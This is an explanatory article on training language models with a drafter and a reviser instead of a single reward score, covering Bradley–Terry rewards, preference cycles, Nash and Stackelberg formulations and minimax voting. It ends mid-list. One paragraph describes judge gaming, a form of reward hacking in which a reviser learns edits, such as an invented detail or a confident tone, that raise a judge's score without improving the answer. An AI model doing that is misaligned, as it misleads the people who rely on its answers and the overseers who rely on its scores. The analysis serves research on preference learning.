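# Draft-and-revise training as an alternative to a single reward score in preference learning

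## What is a commit-then-revise setup?

Draft-and-revise training is a family of methods for training language models on human preferences. One model, the drafter, writes an answer and commits to it. A second model, the reviser, reads that answer and is trained to write one that people would prefer. The drafter and reviser are often the same network given different prompts. The more common approach gives each answer a single score and trains one model to raise it.

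*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example. A Reddit user who depends on caffeine has mostly given up soft drinks, now takes caffeinated vitamin gummies at about $20 a month, and asks for a better option. Asked for a precise and concise summary of the post, the model writes a draft that mentions "a vitamin with caffeine in it" that is "pretty expensive". The model then receives the post again with the draft attached, and writes a revision that gives the brand of the gummies and the monthly price. Little else changes, and the summary grows from 35 words to 39.

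The second prompt can be more or less explicit that the draft should be improved. Choi and colleagues label the draft an example summary and repeat the original request, so the model must have learned in training to do better than the example. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows the draft as the assistant's previous reply and adds a user message: "Improve the previous answer!"

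Readers may disagree about whether the longer summary is better. Someone who wants to recommend a cheaper product needs the brand and the price, but someone who puts more weight on "concise" may prefer the draft. Preference learning uses these choices as a training signal.

### From comparisons to a single score

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy, and training changes it by making some answers more likely and others less likely.

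Hardly anyone can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the field to problems like this, where the goal is hard to specify. The basic data point is a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees one prompt and two answers and chooses one answer. The probability that $y$ wins against $y'$ is written $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$. Choi and colleagues specify that the randomness comes from the choice of the person to ask. A value of 0.7 therefore means that seven people in ten would pick $y$, but it doesn't measure how strongly any of them feels.

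To get from comparisons to a score, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden number $r$, its scalar reward, and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two such numbers:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must beat C about 88% of the time, even if people comparing A and C directly would choose A more or less often. The rewards also put all answers to a prompt in one order, so they can't represent a preference cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

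A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that reads the model's final internal state and puts out one number. They then fit it to the recorded choices by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

a loss that falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by example, then train a reward model on people's choices, and finally let the policy write answers and adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's account of OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case, gives a sense of scale. People ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and the last stage used about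 31,000 prompts. That stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the policy matches a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it. The reference model is usually the model from before this stage. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward.

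The penalty is there because the reward model is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective". It was trained on a limited set of answers, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce text that scores well but isn't good.

### Judging two answers side by side

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately. A preference model takes two answers and returns the probability that the first one wins, so its preferences need not form a single ranking. The terminology is slightly confusing because Lambert also uses "preference model" for the Bradley–Terry reward model. The game-theory papers reserve the term for the function of two answers, which seems better because it distinguishes the two kinds of model.

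Pásztor and colleagues describe two ways to get such a function. One is to train a classifier on pairs that people have labelled. The other is to prompt an existing language model to choose, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert reprints a widely used judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the model writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict of A, B or tie, based on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence the verdict, which suggests that the benchmark's designers expected these biases.

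"Judge" is a convenient word for anything that scores or compares answers, whether a reward model, a preference model, a prompted language model or a person. Once there is a judge, there is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's answer beats another's. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and a given prompt, it weights every possible pair of answers by how often the two policies would produce that pair:

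$$\text{win rate of } \pi \text{ over } \pi' \;=\; \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi'(y' \mid x)\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the judge. In Choi and colleagues' summarisation tests, GPT-4 compares the model's summaries with human-written reference summaries on 1,024 test examples. A score of 60% would mean that GPT-4 picked the model's summary six times in ten. How well that score reflects human readers' preferences depends on how often they agree with GPT-4.

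### What the reviser sees

In a commit-then-revise setup, the drafter receives only the prompt and samples a draft $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$. The reviser receives the prompt and the finished draft and samples $y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x, y)$. Once the draft is finished, the drafter cannot change it, argue for it or respond to the revision.

Pásztor and colleagues take the idea from Stackelberg games, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. They call the drafter the Leader and the reviser the Follower. Their Follower sees the draft before replying, whereas a standard follower knows only the leader's policy, meaning the odds of each possible move. If a drafter is equally likely to write a blunt summary or a chatty one, a standard follower needs a reply that does tolerably well against both, while the reviser can respond to the summary that was written.

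A commit-then-revise setup differs from related methods because the reviser sees a committed draft before writing. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), two policies also compete for a judge's preference, but they write at the same time without seeing each other's text. Best-of-N sampling draws several independent answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In debate, both sides can reply to each other before a judge decides.

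The drafter can still learn to account for the revision that follows. Choi and colleagues train it to write drafts that even a good reviser can improve only slightly, and Pásztor and colleagues have a similar aim. Both methods use the same network as drafter and reviser, which saves memory. The process can also repeat, with each revision serving as the next draft.

### Three choices that separate the designs

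Many systems draft and then revise, but they work quite differently. Most of the differences come from three choices.

One question is whether the reviser was trained. Any chat model will attempt a revision when told to, so the simplest design is to instruct one to revise. The obvious way to train a reviser is to have it imitate corrected versions paired with their drafts. Choi and colleagues object that collections of these pairs are expensive to build. They also point out that a model can learn to produce the corrected answer directly from the prompt and ignore the draft, in which case it has not learned to revise.

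Setups also differ in what the reviser receives besides the draft. A reviser given only the draft has to find the faults itself. It may also be given a written criticism, which may come from the same model, a separate critic or a person. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates "intrinsic" revision, where one model drafts, criticises and revises unaided, from revision that uses outside signals such as search results or a program's output. A gain that depends on outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

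Setups also differ in how they score the outcome. Some judge whether the revision is better than the draft, while others give the revision a scalar reward by itself. Others check the final answer against a known solution or run a test on it, which works for arithmetic and code but not for summaries.

Choi and colleagues argue that a reviser rewarded only on its final answer has no incentive to use the draft. That seems right, but scoring by comparison does not fully solve the problem. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward is the best reply to every draft, and an ideal reviser without a KL penalty would write that answer regardless of the draft. The draft would then help only a less than ideal reviser, by giving it a starting point. If preferences form a cycle, however, the best revision depends on the draft.

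With these choices in hand, the main families are easy to place:

- Prompted self-revision leaves the model as it is: in Self-Refine, a 2023 method that *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes, a model writes feedback on its own answer and rewrites it, over several passes.
- Revision with outside help also needs no training, and adds evidence from tools, people or other models to the draft.
- Reward-trained revisers learn from a score or a correctness check; *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over successive attempts, and S²R, which also trains the model to verify its own work.
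- Critic-and-reviser systems train a separate model to write the criticism, a group that the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats alongside methods in which the model evaluates itself.
- Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, has a model criticise and rewrite its answers in the light of written principles and then trains on the rewrites.
- Preference-trained pairs optimise drafter and reviser together, show the reviser the draft without criticism, and score by comparison; the method of Choi and colleagues, SRPO, belongs here, and so does that of Pásztor and colleagues, Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF).

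SRPO and SLHF are the direct alternatives to the single reward score. The other families are useful mostly as evidence of whether revision works and what a reviser needs to do it well.

### Two claims and a worry

Pásztor and colleagues make two separate claims for training a drafter and a reviser. The first is that the sequential game between them captures preference structures that no single reward can represent, especially cycles. The second is that it improves answers at inference time (when the finished model is in use) without further training or outside feedback. They want the second benefit because training data pools the tastes of many people, while each answer goes to one person. Someone who dislikes the first answer can ask for another, and a reviser that has seen the rejected text can write something different.

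Either claim could hold without the other. A reviser might improve answers even when their quality fits a single order, as an editor does by fixing typos. So a high win rate for revisions over a policy trained on scalar rewards would not establish the first claim, since the reviser also had a second attempt. Testing the first claim requires preferences that don't fit a single order. Testing the second requires comparing the revision with a new answer produced with the same amount of computation.

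Both claims also depend on the judge. Pásztor and colleagues say a key limitation is their reliance on a preference function that is well specified and representative of the people it stands for. The risk is judge gaming, a form of reward hacking in which a policy raises the judge's score without improving the answer by the standard the judge is supposed to represent. A reviser is well placed to do this because it starts from a complete text and, over thousands of training rounds, can learn which edits raise the score, perhaps an extra detail or a more confident tone. In the caffeine example, the brand and the price both come from the Reddit post. A judge that didn't check the post might have scored an invented price just as highly. A KL penalty would not reliably have prevented this, since it measures how far the reviser has moved from its reference model, not whether the price is true.

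## What can a single reward score not represent?

Pásztor and colleagues use a population of three groups to show how consistent people can produce a preference cycle. Suppose the groups rank three answers to the same prompt like this:

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45% | A over B over C |
| 35% | B over C over A |
| 20% | C over A over B |

The 45% group and the 20% group both rank A above B, so A beats B 65% of the time. B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The population therefore has no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by majority. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

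### Fitting one score to a cycle

Suppose a developer collects equally many votes on each pair and fits Bradley–Terry rewards to them. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) \;=\; \sum_{j \neq i} p(i \succ j)$$

The right-hand side is 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10 for A, 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15 for B and 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75 for C. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards must be in the same order as these totals, with B highest.

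The fit gets the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. It gives B a 52% chance of beating A, but B wins 35% of the time, and it gives A a 62% chance of beating C, but A wins 45% of the time. Without a KL penalty, RLHF would train the policy to answer B every time, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

The result also depends on which pairs people happened to compare. If one pair is missing, the Bradley–Terry model fits the other two exactly and infers the missing one from them:

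| Missing pair | Highest reward | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | A beats C 88% of the time | 45% |
| A and B | B | B beats A 83% of the time | 35% |
| B and C | C | C beats B 69% of the time | 20% |

The population is the same in every row, so the choice of comparisons in effect determines which answer comes out best. Collecting more votes on the same pairs would only increase the statistical confidence in that result.

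*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem from game theory to isolate what a single score misses. It writes each win probability $p$ as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These log-odds split in exactly one way into a difference between two scores and a remainder that averages to zero across each answer's comparisons with the others. In the example, the scores are 0.26 for B, 0.14 for A and −0.40 for C. The remainder is 0.74 in favour of A against B, B against C, and C against A. On its own, the remainder would produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each answer beats the next 68% of the time.

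*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward score can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, rewards also determine the size of each majority, so they can fail to fit the votes even when there is no cycle.

### The Nash solution

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, skips the reward and trains its two competing policies on the preference function directly:

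$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,p(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $p(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)$ is the win rate of $\pi$ over $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The game is symmetric, so each player wins half the time at the solution. Without the KL penalties, this means no other policy can beat the Nash policy on average.

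For the three groups, the Nash policy without a KL penalty answers A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. Each answer's share equals the winning margin between the other two. B beats C by 60 points, so A gets 60%. To check, an opponent who always answers A would win

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.5$$

of the comparisons against this mixture, and the same sum for B or C also gives 0.5. B, the winner under the Bradley–Terry fit, now appears one time in ten. The solution depends only on the preference function, so it doesn't shift with the number of votes on each pair. A preference model still has to guess at a pair that nobody compared, though.

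Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, the Nash policy mixes several answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a policy trained on a reward tends to collapse onto one answer. However, the mixture is not proportional to how many people favour each answer. The 35% of people whose favourite is B see it 10% of the time, while the 20% whose favourite is C see it 30% of the time.

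Pásztor and colleagues instead object that a random policy is a poor fit for uses that need consistent answers. In their game, the drafter would always write A, and the reviser would reply with C.

### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues consider a model in which three or more labellers each rank $n$ answers at random, possibly favouring some answers over others. They prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. With three labellers, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the model's labellers draw their rankings independently, and there is a limit to how much better one answer can be than the rest. Real people agree much more than these labellers do when one answer is plainly wrong.

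Pásztor and colleagues measured how often preferences formed cycles in their experiments on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each validation prompt they took 20 answers, five from each of four models, and drew a graph with an arrow for every pairwise preference. They found cycles in 57% of the graphs.

The votes in these comparisons came from five Bradley–Terry reward models, not from people. The researchers trained one model per attribute, and an answer's win probability is the share of attributes on which it scores at least as high as its rival. This reproduces the structure of the three groups, because each model ranks answers consistently but by a different attribute. For instance, verbosity counts against an answer, but a more helpful answer may need to be longer. Cycles are therefore to be expected.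 The models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were also weak, agreeing with held-out human ratings only 59% to 61% of the time, so some of the disagreement among the models is probably error.

The 57% also makes cycles seem more common than they are. A graph counts if even one of the 1,140 groups of three among its twenty answers is cyclic. If cyclic groups occurred independently, a rate below one in a thousand would produce the 57%. They probably cluster, which would make the true rate higher, but three given answers may still rarely form a cycle.

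Votes between criteria produce cycles elsewhere too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which language model is better. A search over combinations of three metrics found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately constructs cyclic test data by switching from one criterion to another between pairs. These results show that a majority vote among conflicting criteria easily produces cycles, but it is much less clear that people compare answers by taking such a vote.

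There is some evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, but it comes from choices between gambles. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reanalysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between options such as a 29% chance of $500 and a 32% chance of $475. People's more frequent choices formed cycles in 21% of possible cases in one dataset and 15% in the other.

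Economists have long argued over whether such cycles are noise, since a person who is nearly indifferent might choose either way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to test this. People choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent, so a cycle that comes from noise should include at least one slow choice. In 54% of the cycles in one dataset and 90% in the other, every choice was fast. Typically, people accepted a series of trades, each giving up a little money for slightly better odds, but then chose the first option over the last when offered the two together.

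In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum found a much lower rate of transitivity violations, about 3%. He had 220 people judge each problem four times and used the repeats to separate real violations from response errors. We can learn little from either rate about chatbot answers, which differ in many more ways than a prize and a probability.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, is the largest source of human votes on chatbots. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the Bradley–Terry model on 1.8 million of these votes. More flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles, reduced prediction error on held-out votes by at most about 0.02%. They did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that were absent from their training data.

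Bakshi and colleagues did find another kind of failure, in which a single score understates how often the better of two closely related models wins. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. This is probably because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably.

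This could matter for draft-and-revise training, since a revision is often a near-copy of the draft. A scalar reward might rank the two correctly but understate how often people would prefer the better one. The evidence is unsettled. In a dataset of human votes on summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same policy, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

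Cycles among the answers to one prompt could also average out in Arena votes, because the votes compare models across many prompts and people judge each prompt only once. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) reports that when model $i$ beat model $j$ and $j$ beat $k$ by majority in Arena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order 77% of the time. The other 23% is not a count of cycles, because a few unlucky votes on a rarely compared pair can also make the ranking break that order.

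Language-model judges are easier to study because they can compare every pair of answers to a prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this with answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers from three models, its verdicts fit no single order on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the rate was highest when the models were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each pair.

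Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, explains much of this non-transitivity. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had at least one verdict that depended on the order of the answers. Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than using a random order. But some cases remained even on prompts where every verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more non-transitive verdicts. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, they found no cycles between models.

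Preference cycles seem common when votes across several criteria decide each comparison, and much rarer when a competent judge compares answers directly. None of these studies had many people vote on every pair among many answers to one prompt, the measurement needed to settle how much a scalar reward loses in training.

### The case for keeping a score

Assuming a single order is useful because every comparison that involves an answer can then inform that answer's score, and the scores give a prediction for pairs that nobody compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this is how Chatbot Arena can rank models that were never compared directly.

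Pooling comparisons can help even when the judge isn't fully consistent. AlpacaEval normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues instead had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 models with each other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes a similar case for human data. It describes the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation of noisy, partly cyclic preferences, and attributes the cycles to near ties, subjective tasks and conflicting groups of annotators. Its training pipeline corrects or down-weights votes when they create cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. This seems sensible for near ties, but when groups conflict it discards real preferences, as it would in the three-group example.

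So far, preference models that can represent cycles have brought small gains in accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained several models on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is usually to pick the best of four answers. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10% and a general preference model, which can represent cycles, scored 70.08%. A hybrid with a scalar part and a cyclic part scored 70.95%. Many of the questions have a correct answer, so a cyclic part may not help much on this benchmark.

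Huang and colleagues prove that a general preference model of any fixed size will fail on some populations where three or more answers form a cycle and another answer beats them all. The hybrid can handle these cases because its scalar part can give the answer that beats the others a high enough reward.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain from training a policy on a general preference model. Their model compares answers along three learned dimensions, and their method rescales each dimension so that the policy can't raise its total just by, say, writing longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the policy won 56.5% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo's answers. A policy trained by similar reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward won 41.9%.

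That gain isn't good evidence that cycles matter. When Umer and colleagues used the same type of preference model in an older self-play method, its win rate was 39.5%, against 42.6% for the Bradley–Terry reward. The preference model could represent cycles in both methods, so the gain probably comes from tracking several qualities separately, and a set of scalar rewards might achieve much of that.

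Majority rule may not be the right target either. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF may fail to settle on a Condorcet winner even when one exists, and that can be a better result. Suppose 51% of people rank A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A. A is the Condorcet winner because 51% prefer it to each rival, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always answers A, which 49% of people like least. A Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of votes on each pair scores B highest, and everyone ranks B first or second.

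For the original three groups, the most direct fix is to give each group its own score. Each group's ranking is consistent, so three scalar rewards represent the population completely. A system that knew each user's group could then give everyone their favourite answer. Without that knowledge, always answering A gives 45% of people their favourite, always answering B gives 35%, and the Nash mixture gives 36.5% on average. Knowing the user therefore matters much more here than choosing between a single reward and the Nash mixture. But a developer has to work out each user's tastes from a few votes, and those tastes have to stay the same.

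### Do the votes record preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people's ratings often don't reflect what they actually prefer. Survey researchers have found over decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

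Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a stable preference. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so 25 in 44 is not the rate across the dataset. A second dataset, PluriHarms, is more useful for estimating a rate because it asks people how harmful a prompt is and includes some requests in two wordings. In 17% of these repeats, an annotator's two scores were more than 30 points apart.

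These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer Bradley–Terry model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could fit the noisy patterns, but they argue that an unstable preference should be treated differently from no preference at all. A separate score for each user would face the same problem, because some users may have no settled taste to learn.

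Noisy votes also weaken the evidence for cycles, since people who have no preference among three answers will produce some cycles by chance. A general preference model can learn such a cycle as if it were a real preference, and a reviser trained on that model would learn to follow it. A scalar reward can't make this mistake because it can't represent a cycle. It can still learn a steady bias, such as the leniency of inconsistent annotators towards harmful prompts, because a bias in one direction fits into a single order.

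## How does training a drafter against a reviser work?

Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), which Pásztor and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, trains the drafter and the reviser on one quantity, the probability that people prefer the draft to the revision. Training pushes the drafter to raise that probability and the reviser to lower it:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\Big(\sum_{y'}\omega(y'\mid x,y)\,p(y\succ y'\mid x)+\beta_R\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}})\Big)-\beta_D\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

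The innermost sum in the formula is the draft's chance of winning, averaged over the revisions $y'$ that the reviser $\omega$ might write in reply to the draft $y$. The next term is the reviser's KL penalty, which has a plus sign because the reviser is minimising. This term is inside the sum over drafts, so it penalises the reviser separately for how far it moves from its reference model after each draft. The last term is the drafter's penalty, which has a minus sign because the drafter is maximising. The two penalty weights, $\beta_R$ and $\beta_D$, can differ.

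The NLHF objective looks almost the same, except that its second player doesn't see the draft.

### The reviser's best reply

The problem can be solved backwards, starting with the reviser. Suppose the draft is already on the page. One answer's loss is the other's win, so lowering $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the same as raising $p(y'\succ y\mid x)$, and the reviser's problem becomes

$$\max_{\omega}\;\sum_{y'}\omega(y'\mid x,y)\,p(y'\succ y\mid x)-\beta_R\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}})$$

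This is the RLHF objective again. The prompt now includes the draft, and the reward is the chance of beating that draft. Pásztor and colleagues can therefore use the known solution to RLHF:

$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)=\frac{\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,\exp\big(p(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta_R\big)}{Z(x,y)}$$

Here $Z(x,y)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible revisions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The reviser's objective equals $\beta_R\log Z(x,y)-\beta_R\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the reviser, and the second is zero when $\omega=\omega^*$ and negative otherwise, so no other reviser does as well as $\omega^*$.

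The drafter's policy doesn't appear in the solution, so the best reply to a given draft is the same no matter how often the drafter writes it.

In the example with three groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, a reviser facing A can repeat A and win half the time, write B and win 35% of the time, or write C and win 55% of the time. With a reference model that gives each answer a third and a penalty of 0.1, the exponentials of win rate divided by penalty are about 148 for A, 33 for B and 245 for C. The reviser therefore writes A 35% of the time, B 8% and C 57%. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, C's share approaches 100%, and in the limit the reviser always answers A with C, B with A, and C with B.

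### The drafter's best opening

Once the reviser's reply is known, each draft has a definite value to the drafter:

$$r_D(x,y)=1-\beta_R\log Z(x,y)$$

The drafter maximises the average of $r_D$ minus its own KL penalty, so this is RLHF once more, with the solution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_D(x,y)/\beta_D\big)$$

With both penalties at 0.1 and uniform reference models, the example comes out like this:

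| Draft | Likeliest revision | Draft's win rate against its best reply | $r_D$ | How often the drafter writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (57%) | 45% | 0.504 | 61% |
| B | A (81%) | 35% | 0.439 | 31% |
| C | B (93%) | 20% | 0.302 | 8% |

The value $r_D$ is higher than the win rate against the best reply for two reasons. The KL penalty stops the reviser from always giving its best reply, and the objective also adds that penalty to $r_D$. A draft therefore gets a higher value if it makes the reviser move far from its reference model.

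In their published proof, Pásztor and colleagues leave that credit out of the drafter's reward, which would give A 70% instead of 61%. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that a unique solution exists. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives the complete formula.

Choi and colleagues point out that when the two penalties are equal and the reference models are uniform, the drafter's probability of writing each answer is proportional to the chance that the ideal reviser would leave it unchanged. Those chances are 35% for A, 18% for B and 5% for C, and scaling them to add up to 100% gives the last column of the table.

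### One solution, or a predictable one

With both KL penalties above zero, the game has exactly one solution, called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Each penalty gives its player a single best policy. The drafter's penalty also keeps every draft possible, provided that the reference model gives every answer some chance, so the reviser has a single best reply to each draft. If the drafter never wrote B, any reply to B would be equally good for the reviser.

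Without penalties, the game always has a solution in which neither player randomises. For a given draft, the reviser's win rate is an average over the revisions it might write, so it can do no better than always writing the revision most likely to win. The same argument then applies to the drafter. Randomising helps in rock-paper-scissors because it keeps the opponent guessing, but here the reviser sees the draft before replying. The drafter in the example always writes A, because A's worst result, 45%, is better than the worst result of either other draft. There may be other solutions if two drafts tie. With three groups of equal size, for instance, the drafter does equally well with any mixture of drafts.

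Real training falls between these cases. Pásztor and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.001 for their main experiments, which would make both players in the three-answer example almost perfectly predictable. But a language model can write far more than three answers. If the reference model gives a particular long answer a probability of $e^{-200}$, a drafter that always writes that answer has a KL divergence of 200. At this penalty, that lowers its objective by 0.2, as much as losing 20 percentage points of win rate. So even a small penalty can keep the drafter from always writing the same text.

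### The drafter still has a scalar reward

The derivation qualifies the claim that SLHF avoids scalar rewards, because the drafter's reward $r_D(x,y)$ is one number for each answer to a prompt and puts all answers in one order. That number is the answer's win rate against the best reply, adjusted for the penalties. It follows from the preference function alone, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to votes on whatever pairs people happened to compare.

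The cycle remains only in the reviser's choices. For any one draft, the reviser also maximises a scalar, but that scalar depends on the draft, and the three resulting orders in the example disagree. For instance, the reviser ranks C highest when the draft is A, but B highest when the draft is C.

It therefore matters which answer the user sees. In the example, the drafter picks A, which has the highest reward of the three, and the reviser replaces it with C, which beats A by 55 to 45 but loses to B by 80 to 20. A user who sees only the revision gets C, the answer with the lowest reward.

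The pair makes more sense if the user sees both answers and keeps the one they prefer. A followed by C gives 65% of people their favourite and the rest their second choice. A followed by B would do better, giving 80% their favourite and the rest their second choice. But the reviser avoids B because B would lose a vote against A by 65 to 35, even though A is the favourite of most people who would vote against B, and they would keep it anyway. So training a reviser to beat the draft differs somewhat from training it to help the people who didn't like the draft.

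If one answer is preferred to each alternative more than half the time, the ideal drafter writes it and the ideal reviser, prompted to "Improve the previous answer!", repeats it. Against the draft, a copy wins exactly half the time and any other answer wins less often.

This can fail with a KL penalty. Take the earlier example in which 51% of people rank A over B over C and 49% rank B over C over A. With a uniform reference model and a penalty of 0.1, a reviser given A as the draft repeats it only 36% of the time and writes B and C 32% of the time each. It writes B and C equally often, even though everyone prefers B to C, because its reward depends only on how a revision compares with the draft, and both win 49% of votes against A.

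### A voting rule from 1969

Without penalties, the drafter picks the answer whose worst head-to-head result is best. Voting theorists call this rule minimax, or the Simpson–Kramer method, after Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977), who proposed it. The ideal drafter has the same merits and faults as this rule.

In *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, Holliday and Pacuit (2023) state the rule in terms of margins. In the example, A wins because its worst defeat is by 10 points, while B's is by 30 and C's is by 60. If a Condorcet winner exists, minimax picks it. Otherwise it picks the answer that would need the fewest extra voters to become one. With 100 people, A would need 11 extra voters to beat both rivals, B would need 31 and C 61.

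Holliday and Pacuit also credit minimax with two properties that many voting rules lack:

- Adding a voter who ranks the winner first never makes it lose. For a drafter, this means that extra votes from people whose favourite is its current answer won't push it to a different one.
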